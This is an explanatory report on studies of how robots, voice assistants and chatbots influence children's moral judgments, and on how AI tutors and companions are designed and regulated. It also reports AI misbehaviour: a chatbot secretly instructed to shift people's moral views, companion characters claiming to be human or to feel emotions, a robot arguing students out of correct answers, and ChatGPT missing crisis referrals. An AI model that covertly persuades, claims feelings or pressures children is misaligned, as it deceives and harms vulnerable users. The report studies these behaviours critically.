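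The study doesn't show that dolls have a special influence on children's morals, although the table may seem to suggest it. One result can be significant and another not without any real difference between them. Children with the doll changed their answers about morals and about conventions about equally often. The published statistics suggest that about six of the 12 children with the doll changed at least one moral answer, compared with four of the 14 with the adult and none of the 14 in the control group. On those figures, the doll probably did influence what children said, but the difference between the doll and the adult could easily be due to chance.

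Williams and colleagues made all six comparisons in the table without correcting for their number, which raises the chance that at least one would appear significant by chance. The simplest correction divides .05 by six, giving a threshold of about .008, and only the adult's overall influence meets it. This may understate the evidence for the doll's influence. If the counts above are right, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for counts, gives a p-value of about .004 for the doll's effect on moral answers, below the corrected threshold. Still, this was an unexpected result from 12 children, and someone should repeat the experiment with more.

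### A forbidden box

Thirty-one of the children took a second test. A researcher gave the child a box as a treat, asked her not to look inside, and left to fetch her parent. Once a minute for five minutes, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, at first only mentioning a surprise in the box and finally telling her to look inside.

The doll did not lead children to open the box sooner. They waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll and 4 minutes 53 seconds alone, compared with 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult. Only eight children opened the box before the five minutes were up, and six of those were with the adult.

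Only eight children took this test with the doll, so the study could have missed a modest influence. Even if the doll could persuade three children in ten, there would be about a one-in-four chance that no more than one of the eight would give in. The adult's age was also an advantage, separate from being human, because a child might think that a grownup can overrule a researcher who has left the room but would hardly expect a toddler to. Williams and colleagues would have preferred a child as the human partner but thought it unethical to train one for the role. They expect that a machine that looks or sounds like an adult would have more influence than Cayla did.

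### Testing the doll and telling it off

Williams and colleagues suggest that some children who agreed with the doll were testing it. A child they call Jamie heard the doll approve of teasing, stared at it and chose "not OK". When the doll approved of the next thing too, Jamie looked at it again and chose "OK", and did the same for the following two questions. Jamie may have been persuaded, wanted to fit in, or been curious about what the doll would do. The researchers could have learned more by taking the doll away and asking the questions a third time.

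Other children treated the doll as a younger child who needed to learn how to behave. When it encouraged Casey to look in the box, he called it naughty and moved the box farther away. Avery never agreed with its answers and often scolded it, yet he said afterward that it always told the truth because it was "a very nice doll". Children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness were unrelated to how often they agreed with it, though only 11 children gave those ratings.

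A hidden researcher operated the doll from a phone, so the experiment does not show whether toys on sale would approve of hitting. The doll also gave no reasons. A chatbot could give reasons for calling a particular bit of teasing harmless, and children may find that harder to dismiss.

Casey evidently expected the doll to follow the same rules as he did. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that preschoolers also judge robots largely by how they behave. In Changsha, China, 36 children averaging 5.7 years old heard about people and robots who had kept or broken conventions, for example by waiting in line or cutting in. They then saw pictures of a vehicle heading toward some of these characters and decided whether to divert it onto a road where others stood. They rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate each decision was. Another 38 children, averaging 5.9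 years old, did the same task with people and robots who had protected or hurt others.

In both studies, the children diverted the vehicle nearly every time to save well-behaved characters, and almost never to save badly behaved ones at the expense of well-behaved ones. In the study of conventions, they rated their decisions similarly for people and robots. In the moral study, they thought it more appropriate to save a person who had hurt others than a robot that had. For example, when the characters on the other road had hurt others too, the average ratings were 2.78 for saving people and 2.28 for saving robots. The children may have thought that even a bad person can suffer, but Zeng and colleagues did not ask them about this. The difference between the moral and conventional studies was not statistically significant (p = .08), so preschoolers may not treat robots differently in the two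 kinds of case.

These children were judging robots, not learning values from them. An experimenter had first explained which behavior was good and which was bad, and only children who understood this went on to the main task. Their answers show that preschoolers can judge a robot by a standard they already have. When the doll challenged the standard itself, children seem to have held to it less steadily.

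### Curiosity and persistence

Machines may also influence children by example, without giving moral opinions. In *Can Children Catch Curiosity from a Social Robot?* (Gordon, Breazeal and Engel, 2015), children played an educational tablet app with a robot that behaved like a younger child and worked without a hidden operator. The robot acted curious with some children but not with others. Children who played with the curious robot scored higher afterward on some measures of curiosity but not others. The abstract mentions no later test and no test of whether the children were more curious with other people.

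Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer*, tried to pass on to children a "growth mindset", the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort, as opposed to a "fixed mindset", the belief that abilities cannot change. Forty children aged five to nine took turns solving puzzles with Tega, an autonomous plush robot the size of a teddy bear. For half the children, Tega chose harder puzzles when it could and praised effort, with lines such as "you are not afraid of a challenge". For the others, it chose puzzles no harder than the child's and made neutral comments.

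Before and after the game, the children heard pairs of statements from two cartoon characters and chose which character was more like them. For example, one character liked school because she was good at the things they did there, and the other because she learned to get better at them. Each child's score was how many growth statements, like the second one, they chose out of ten.

| Robot | Children | Before | After |
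|---|---|---|---|
| Growth mindset | 16 | 7.63 | 8.06 |
| Neutral | 17 | 6.94 | 6.59 |

The two groups differed significantly afterward, but nearly half of that difference (0.69 of 1.47 points) existed before they met the robot. The changes were small, a rise of 0.43 points in one group and a fall of 0.35 in the other, and the difference between these changes was only just significant (p = .045). In the study's favor, the robot never used any of the test statements, and the test asked about school, so the children were doing more than repeating what Tega had said about puzzles.

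Park and colleagues also gave the children a hard puzzle with no time limit and recorded how the pauses between their moves changed. On average, children with the neutral robot slowed down a little, while children with the growth-mindset robot kept a steady pace. But Tega was still beside them praising their effort, so they may have kept going because of the encouragement rather than because they had adopted its attitude. The study took place in one session, and Park and colleagues did not test the children again later or see whether they persisted when working with a teacher or another child.

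### Sharing

In Peter, Kühne and Barco's *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot playing four rounds of a game against a computer, and after each round they could give stickers away. Children gave away more of their own stickers if the robot was very generous than if it was only slightly generous. The very generous robot also led them to think that sharing is more common among other children.

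In the study by Peter and colleagues, the robot's generosity affected whether children gave anything in the first round but not in later rounds, while its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round. The children may have needed a few rounds to work out how generous the robot was. Every child saw either the generous robot or the less generous one, so the results cannot show whether the generous robot increased sharing or the other reduced it.

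The children's new belief about how much others share may not be why they gave more. In *Do social descriptive norms about generosity change children's sharing*, 101 children aged 4 to 10 learned that other children were either generous or selfish. This changed what they thought others would do, but not how much they shared themselves. Watching someone give stickers away may influence children more than information about what others do, but this is only a guess because the two studies differ in many ways. Children who give stickers away lose something they could have kept, so their giving is better evidence of influence than an answer on a tablet. The abstract of the robot study doesn't mention any test weeks later or any measure of sharing in everyday life.

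### Politeness toward voice assistants

Parents worry that children who give orders to Alexa will start giving orders to people. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether children carry a habit of speech over from a machine to people. Twenty-two children aged 5 to 10 talked with a conversational agent that sometimes slowed down, and they could speed it up by saying "bungo". A parent and a researcher each also spoke slowly to the child.

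According to the University of Washington (2021), most children said "bungo" to their parents, but it became a game or an inside joke about acting like a robot. They rarely said it to the researcher and often waited patiently for the researcher to finish. About 55 percent of parents reported that their child kept using the word at home. Unlike the studies with robots, this one looked at how children behaved with other people and after leaving the laboratory, though parents' reports are not always reliable.

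The results are mildly reassuring, because the children could tell when saying "bungo" would be funny and when it would be rude. But "bungo" is an odd word that obviously belongs to a game, whereas a child who gets used to leaving out "please" may not notice the habit. Hiniker told GeekWire that voice assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

Amazon has added a feature to Alexa that praises children for asking politely. Mandagere (2020) observed five families using such praise, and parents reported that their children, aged 5 to 13, became more polite. The study had no comparison group, and parents who know that a study is about politeness may encourage it themselves. Bonfert and colleagues (2018) had an assistant refuse impolite requests from college students. The students became more polite to it, but perhaps only because they wanted an answer. Neither study shows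 that a voice assistant can teach lasting good manners toward people.

### Whether a change in values lasts

The best recent evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments for more than a day comes from adults. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong (average age 23) rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for a stricter view if it was below. Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later.

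| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, so they do not seem to have noticed the persuasion. Two weeks later the chatbot was no longer arguing with them, so they were probably not just repeating its view to be agreeable.

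One weakness is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating one day tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The neutral conversations would not reveal this drift, because those ratings already averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants also rated the same scenarios each time, and the effect on how much punishment they recommended was inconsistent. The study did not test whether participants treated other people differently.

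No comparable study of children seems to exist, and there is no good evidence on whether children keep or soon forget a moral judgment they hear from a machine. A six-year-old may have less settled views than a 23-year-old and change them more easily, but she also has parents and teachers who correct her every day.

Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, noted a lack of long-term studies of how robots affect children's social and emotional development. They pointed out that robots were expensive and fragile, and that those made for children were not built to hold a child's interest for more than a few weeks or months. These problems are less of an obstacle with chatbots, which many children already use at home.

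Constantinescu and colleagues also describe how a machine might influence children apart from what it says. Some philosophers worry that children could get used to being cruel by mistreating robots that never object. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that robots can also work like imaginary friends, letting children practice affection and moral reasoning, provided that designers do not make the robots pretend to love the child back. On this view, Casey may have gained something by explaining to a doll why they had to wait. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern habits that form over years, which single-session experiments cannot test.

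A test of whether children permanently adopt a machine's values would need a value that is safe to teach. Researchers should not spend weeks persuading children that hitting is fine, but they could use a question on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to divide a prize equally or give more to whoever did more of the work. They could randomly assign children to a chatbot that favors equal shares, one that favors rewarding work, or one that talks about something else. They would first ask each child's opinion with the chatbot listening. Then someone who did not know which chatbot the child had used would ask again in private. Questions about dividing chores would show whether the child had learned a general principle or only an answer about prizes. A month later, the child would divide real stickers between two classmates, one of whom had done more of the work.

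If children favored equal shares only while the chatbot was listening, they were probably going along with it. If they also did so in private and when dividing chores, they had probably adopted its view, at least for the time being. A difference in how the groups divided the stickers a month later would show that the chatbot had changed how children treat other people. If 50 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other divided the stickers equally, the researchers would need about 170 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would then be more than four times the size of the whole doll study.

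The researchers could also add a group that hears the same arguments from a person. Parents would have to know about the lessons beforehand, and some would discuss them at home, which could strengthen the effect or undo it. Parents can also discuss what a chatbot says when their child uses one every day, so the researchers should ask about these conversations instead of trying to prevent them.

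## What the findings imply for AI tutors and companions

Parents can discuss what a chatbot tells their child only if they know what she uses it for, and her reasons for using it can change during a conversation. A girl who opens ChatGPT to finish her fractions homework may go on to ask whether her best friend is angry with her.

The latest British figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which Ofcom, the communications regulator, released on November 24. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81 percent of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these, 53 percent had used one for schoolwork and 9 percent for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young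 people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35 percent of child users did so daily, though it reports the 81 percent figure for ages 11 to 17.

The 9 percent probably leaves out some personal conversations, since a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of this as company. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that policy should not separate companions from ordinary chatbots used for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying model and its design. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to treat tutoring and companionship as two uses of a chatbot that may call for different behavior from the same product.

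### Asking before answering

Before giving a child an answer, a tutor should usually ask what she has tried. Pupils who had solved a problem themselves were better at spotting a robot tutor's mistakes, and a child who has made an attempt at least has something to compare with the tutor's answer.

The most useful trial, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), took place at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. Then they all took an exam without AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the group that practiced without AI.

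| Tool | Score while practicing with it | Score on the exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI, even though they more than doubled their practice scores. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

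The trial does not show how much of the difference came from withholding answers. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right. A current model would make far fewer errors in high school math, so an ordinary chatbot might now mislead students less, but students could copy from it just as easily.

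Two other trials from 2025 had more encouraging results. In one, Google and the math platform Eedi worked with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors, and others received messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and checked by a human tutor. Students in the LearnLM group later solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those with human tutors alone. The tutors sent 76.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts with almost no changes, and they praised its questions for making students think. The researchers called the trial exploratory, and it did not test an AI tutor working unsupervised, because a person checked every message.

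In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested Microsoft Copilot with secondary school students who used it to study English after school for six weeks. Afterward, their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with teachers. All three trials measured learning and provide little evidence about whether students could tell when the tutor was wrong.

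Asking first is slow, and a child who has no idea how to start may find it maddening. Students will also look for ways around it. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, including a Study mode that offers hints and questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that a "Show me the answer" option lets students skip the tutoring, and that they can leave the study hours their parents have set by deleting the prefix "@study". Some way to skip the hints is reasonable, since a student who has failed twice may learn more from a worked solution than from a third hint. A tutor could unlock the solution after a real attempt, though this too needs testing.

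### When a tutor should sound unsure

An AI tutor should express doubt only when it has a reason to, though the evidence for this from children is weak. Constant hedging led people to adopt fewer wrong answers but didn't clearly help them learn, and the participants were probably adults. Much of the argument depends on how much checking a child will tolerate.

A child is far more likely to check three doubtful answers than fifty. But if a tutor expresses doubt about only three answers and its mistake is in another, she could be worse off than if it had expressed no doubt at all, because she will assume the other answers are safe. Developers should therefore measure how often a tutor's expressions of doubt coincide with its mistakes before they let children rely on them.

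Children younger than about eight tend to prefer an exact answer to an honest "I don't know", so they may trust a tutor less when it expresses doubt, even if the doubt is justified. When nobody knows the answer, a tutor can reduce this problem by explaining why and adding something that is known. It should not invent an exact answer to keep a child's trust.

### Sources a child can check

The evidence for showing sources is weaker than the evidence for asking first. Some of the American girls who judged ChatGPT's answers trusted a false list of research papers because it had dates and plausible titles. In another study, most people missed a chatbot's errors even though they had reading materials and internet access. Links could easily make children trust an answer more without helping them check whether it is right.

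A tutor would do better to show the sentence that supports its answer, from a page the child can read. In math, it can suggest a check instead, such as rounding the numbers and multiplying again. The girls were fooled less often in the workshop where several of them did their own multiplication. Checks take time from the lesson, so a tutor should save them for answers that matter or that it has reason to doubt. A five-year-old cannot use a written source and needs a picture, something she can try, or an adult to read with her.

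### When the tutor and the child disagree

A tutor should not argue a child out of a correct answer, as the robot did with most of the Swedish students in the geometry experiment. The study was small and had no control group, but it still gives good reason for caution. The rule is hard to follow because a real tutor normally can't detect its own mistakes when it disagrees with a child.

How often the tutor is wrong in a disagreement depends on the child as well as the tutor. Suppose the tutor is right 98 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the child's mistakes are independent of the tutor's. If the child is right 60 percent of the time, the tutor will be right in 97 percent of their disagreements (0.392 / 0.404), so a tutor that always backed down would nearly always give up a correct answer. If the child is right 95 percent of the time, the tutor will be right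 in only 72 percent of disagreements (0.049 / 0.068), and the child will be right in the other 28 percent.

Arguing harder with weaker students would put the extra pressure on those least likely to resist it, since the Swedish students who gave in had also rated themselves as worse at math. It is safer for the tutor to recheck the work, ask the child how she got her answer, and then give one clear reason for disagreeing. If the tutor and child still disagree, they can test both answers, for instance by putting each back into the equation. This takes longer than telling her she is wrong. Some children will also take any question about their answer as a sign that it is wrong, so the tutor should ask about correct answers too.

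### One question at three ages

A child might ask a tutor how many stars are in our galaxy. Astronomers commonly estimate between 100 billion and 400 billion, but nobody knows the exact number.

If a five-year-old asks how many stars there are, an AI tutor could say that nobody can count them all because many are too faint to see, but that there are more stars than people in the whole world. The comparison matters because children this age think more highly of informants who give them some information. A range of estimates would probably mean little to the child, and a single large number would hide the fact that nobody has counted the stars.

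An AI tutor could first ask an eight-year-old how she would work out the number of candies in a big jar without taking them out. After she tries, it could explain that astronomers also have to estimate, and that they think there are at least 100 billion stars. Children do not consistently accept a smart speaker's ignorance about uncountable quantities until about age ten, so at eight she still needs to hear why an exact answer is impossible.

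The tutor can give a 13-year-old the whole range of estimates and explain the method behind it. Astronomers divide the estimated total mass of the galaxy's stars by the mass of a typical star, but they are unsure how many faint stars there are. The tutor could show her two reliable pages that give different numbers and ask her why they differ, which is good practice for a student who might otherwise trust whichever page looks more professional.

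Suppose each child objects that her big brother said there were a million stars. He is wrong, and the tutor should keep to its answer whatever the child's age. It can tell the five-year-old kindly that there are many more than that. It can ask the eight-year-old how her brother might have found out. It can suggest that the 13-year-old look up Gaia, a European space telescope that has mapped more than a billion stars, to see that a million is too low. Researchers have not tested these replies, and a child's reading and knowledge of astronomy may matter more than her age.

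### Warmth without claims to feelings

A companion should not tell a child that it loves or misses her. Children trusted a robot less when it told them it lacked human psychological capacities, so claiming to have feelings may lead children to trust a machine more than they should. Leaving out such claims may also do little harm to learning, since children were more eager to learn from a robot that could think than from one that could feel.

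The strongest reason to keep a machine's manner warm is that a child may give up without encouragement. The robot that praised children's effort seems to have kept them working on a hard puzzle, but its praise was about the child. A companion can point out that a child has tried three times, or say that losing a pet is hard, without claiming to be sad itself. Preschoolers also preferred to ask a robot that looked at whoever was speaking, so attentive behavior may achieve some of what designers want from pretended emotion.

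An honest companion may disappoint lonely children, and some of them would probably prefer one that claimed to care. Five- and six-year-olds credited an animated panda with emotions after a short storytelling session, and children that young may keep believing a companion has emotions even if it says it doesn't.

OpenAI's rules for users under 18 state that ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user or claim to be conscious. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person." Companion services can be much less restrained. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking characters on Character.ai in November 2026 whether they were human. One replied "Yes, I am", and an imitation of Oscar Wilde claimed to feel pain and joy. These few exchanges don't show how often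 minors hear such claims.

### Agreement and personal advice

A companion can accept that a girl is furious with her brother without agreeing that he deserved to be hit. There is little evidence that agreement changes children's values, and most of it comes from the 12 children who played with the talking doll. But such a change could do more harm than a wrong fact about stars, and avoiding false agreement has little downside if the machine still listens.

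*How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), by Children of the Digital Age, describes tests in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, held 180 conversations about prejudiced beliefs with ten AI systems. The researchers classified about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. Dedicated companions did worse than general assistants. Harmful replies also became more likely as conversations went on, so long conversations deserve particular attention.

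At a rate of one in thirty, a conversation with ten replies would have a 29 percent chance of including at least one high-risk reply if each were independent of the others (1 − (29/30)^10). High-risk replies probably cluster, so fewer conversations should be affected, but those conversations should contain more of them. The testers were not children, so the results show what the systems produced but not what a child would believe. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, also considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. Developers should therefore test whole conversations as well as single answers.

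Constant disagreement would also be a mistake, because a child who gets a lecture whenever she complains about her brother may look for a chatbot that takes her side.

Advice about other people is harder for a chatbot to give, because it has only the child's account. The children in Uppsala readily asked ChatGPT general questions about other people, and many children already ask chatbots for more personal advice. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 23 percent of British children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice, on matters from what to wear to mental health.

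If a boy asks why his cousin went quiet at dinner, an AI companion should ask what happened, suggest more than one explanation, and point out that his cousin may be the only person who knows. This recommendation is based on the companion's limited information, and researchers have not tested whether the approach leads to better decisions than a single confident answer. Refusing to discuss friends at all would probably be worse. Internet Matters found that children use chatbots to rehearse conversations they want to have with friends, which is a sensible way to practice without being laughed at.

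### Sending a child to a trusted adult

When a child describes abuse or a wish to hurt herself, an AI companion should help her reach a person, mostly because of what the machine cannot do. The experiments support this only indirectly, since none of them tracked whether children act on a machine's referral.

Telling a child to talk to her parents doesn't help if her parents are the danger, and some children have no other adult to turn to. According to Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for millions of children*, 12 percent of children were using chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, the figure was 23 percent. A companion could make a better referral by asking the child which adult she feels safe with, suggesting a teacher or relative if she cannot think of one, and offering a helpline she can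 contact herself. It should keep talking to her while she decides, and it should not send her away whenever she mentions being sad, because she may learn not to mention it.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how ChatGPT handles such conversations, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It ran a set of prompts in July and early August 2026 and repeated them after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought necessary, and it fell below the institute's 95 percent threshold on three of five severe harms. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it improves.

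Alerts to parents also failed on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on these accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one test in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert.

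OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The objection is somewhat convincing for the alerts, since most real teenagers' accounts are not brand new. It is less convincing for the missed referrals, because a teenager who describes a plan to kill herself needs a helpline number whatever she has said before. The institute receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

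Alerting parents at the first worrying sentence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 teenagers are in danger in a given month, and a system detects 9 of them but also flags 2 percent of the other 990. Parents would get about 29 alerts, of which only 9 would be correct. Waiting for a pattern would reduce the false alarms but could leave a child in immediate danger without help. A mistaken referral inside the chat does much less harm than a mistaken message to a parent, so referrals should have a lower threshold.

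None of these protections helps a child whom the system misclassifies as an adult. In tests lasting many days, accounts registered with an adult's age never switched to the teen version, even when testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

### What the law requires

In the United States, most of the detailed rules for chatbots used by minors come from the states, and several of the strictest rules have not yet taken effect. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists Australia, California and New York among the places that had enforceable rules for companion chatbots by spring 2026. The table shows some of the main American laws as of December 5, 2026.

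| Law | In force | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human, a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and for known minors, blocks on sexual content and regular breaks |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | From January 1, 2027 | Similar protections, extended to designs that maximize engagement |
| New York S9051B | From January 1, 2027 | Bans on 12 categories of unsafe features for minors |
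| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Main duties from July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, audits, time limits and bans on manipulative behavior |

The California law now in force only loosely reflects the research on humanlike machines. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law's requirements include disclosing that a chatbot is not human, but most school-age children already know that a voice assistant or chatbot is not alive. They would learn more from being told that the chatbot has no feelings.

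California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, with OpenAI's support, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. The ban on flattery does not clearly cover a chatbot that quietly agrees with everything.

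The law also takes unsafe homes into account. When a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a linked parent, if doing so does not put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. After serious self-harm, the operator must notify a parent "if practicable", but that clause does not repeat the exception for unsafe homes.

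Some of the law's other rules could make tutoring harder. By default, it bars companion chatbots from carrying earlier conversations into later ones, though the terms are looser from age 16. This makes it harder for a machine to act like an old friend, but a tutor also needs to remember which mistakes a child tends to make. The law exempts information necessary for user preferences, including "educational settings", but it is unclear whether a record of a child's algebra errors would qualify. The experiments on trust mostly lasted a few minutes, so they provide no basis for the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day.

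New York's law bans outputs that imply a personal or professional relationship with the child, or that the AI presents as its own opinions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. A tutor that calls itself the child's teacher might break the first rule, and one that says "I think your second step is wrong" might break the second. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover educational tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in an interview for *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behavior begins.

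Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A talking companion for seven-year-olds could easily meet all three conditions. The government is considering changes.

The American laws in the table are mainly about relationships, sexual content and self-harm. Adam's Law requires operators to assess risks of physical, financial and severe emotional harm, invasions of privacy and discrimination, so it would not normally cover an AI tutor that confidently taught false history. It also has no rule about whether an AI states doubt accurately or argues a child out of a correct answer. Legislators may be right to leave these matters to schools and developers, since the evidence is still too weak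 to set a legal standard for how much an AI should hedge.

California may also have left a six-month gap in its protections for children. Adam's Law deletes the existing duties toward users whom an operator knows to be minors, such as telling them that they are talking to an AI, but its own main duties don't begin until July 1, 2027. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. If the deletion follows that schedule, some of the specific protections for children will lapse for the first half of 2027, though operators will still need a suicide protocol for all users.
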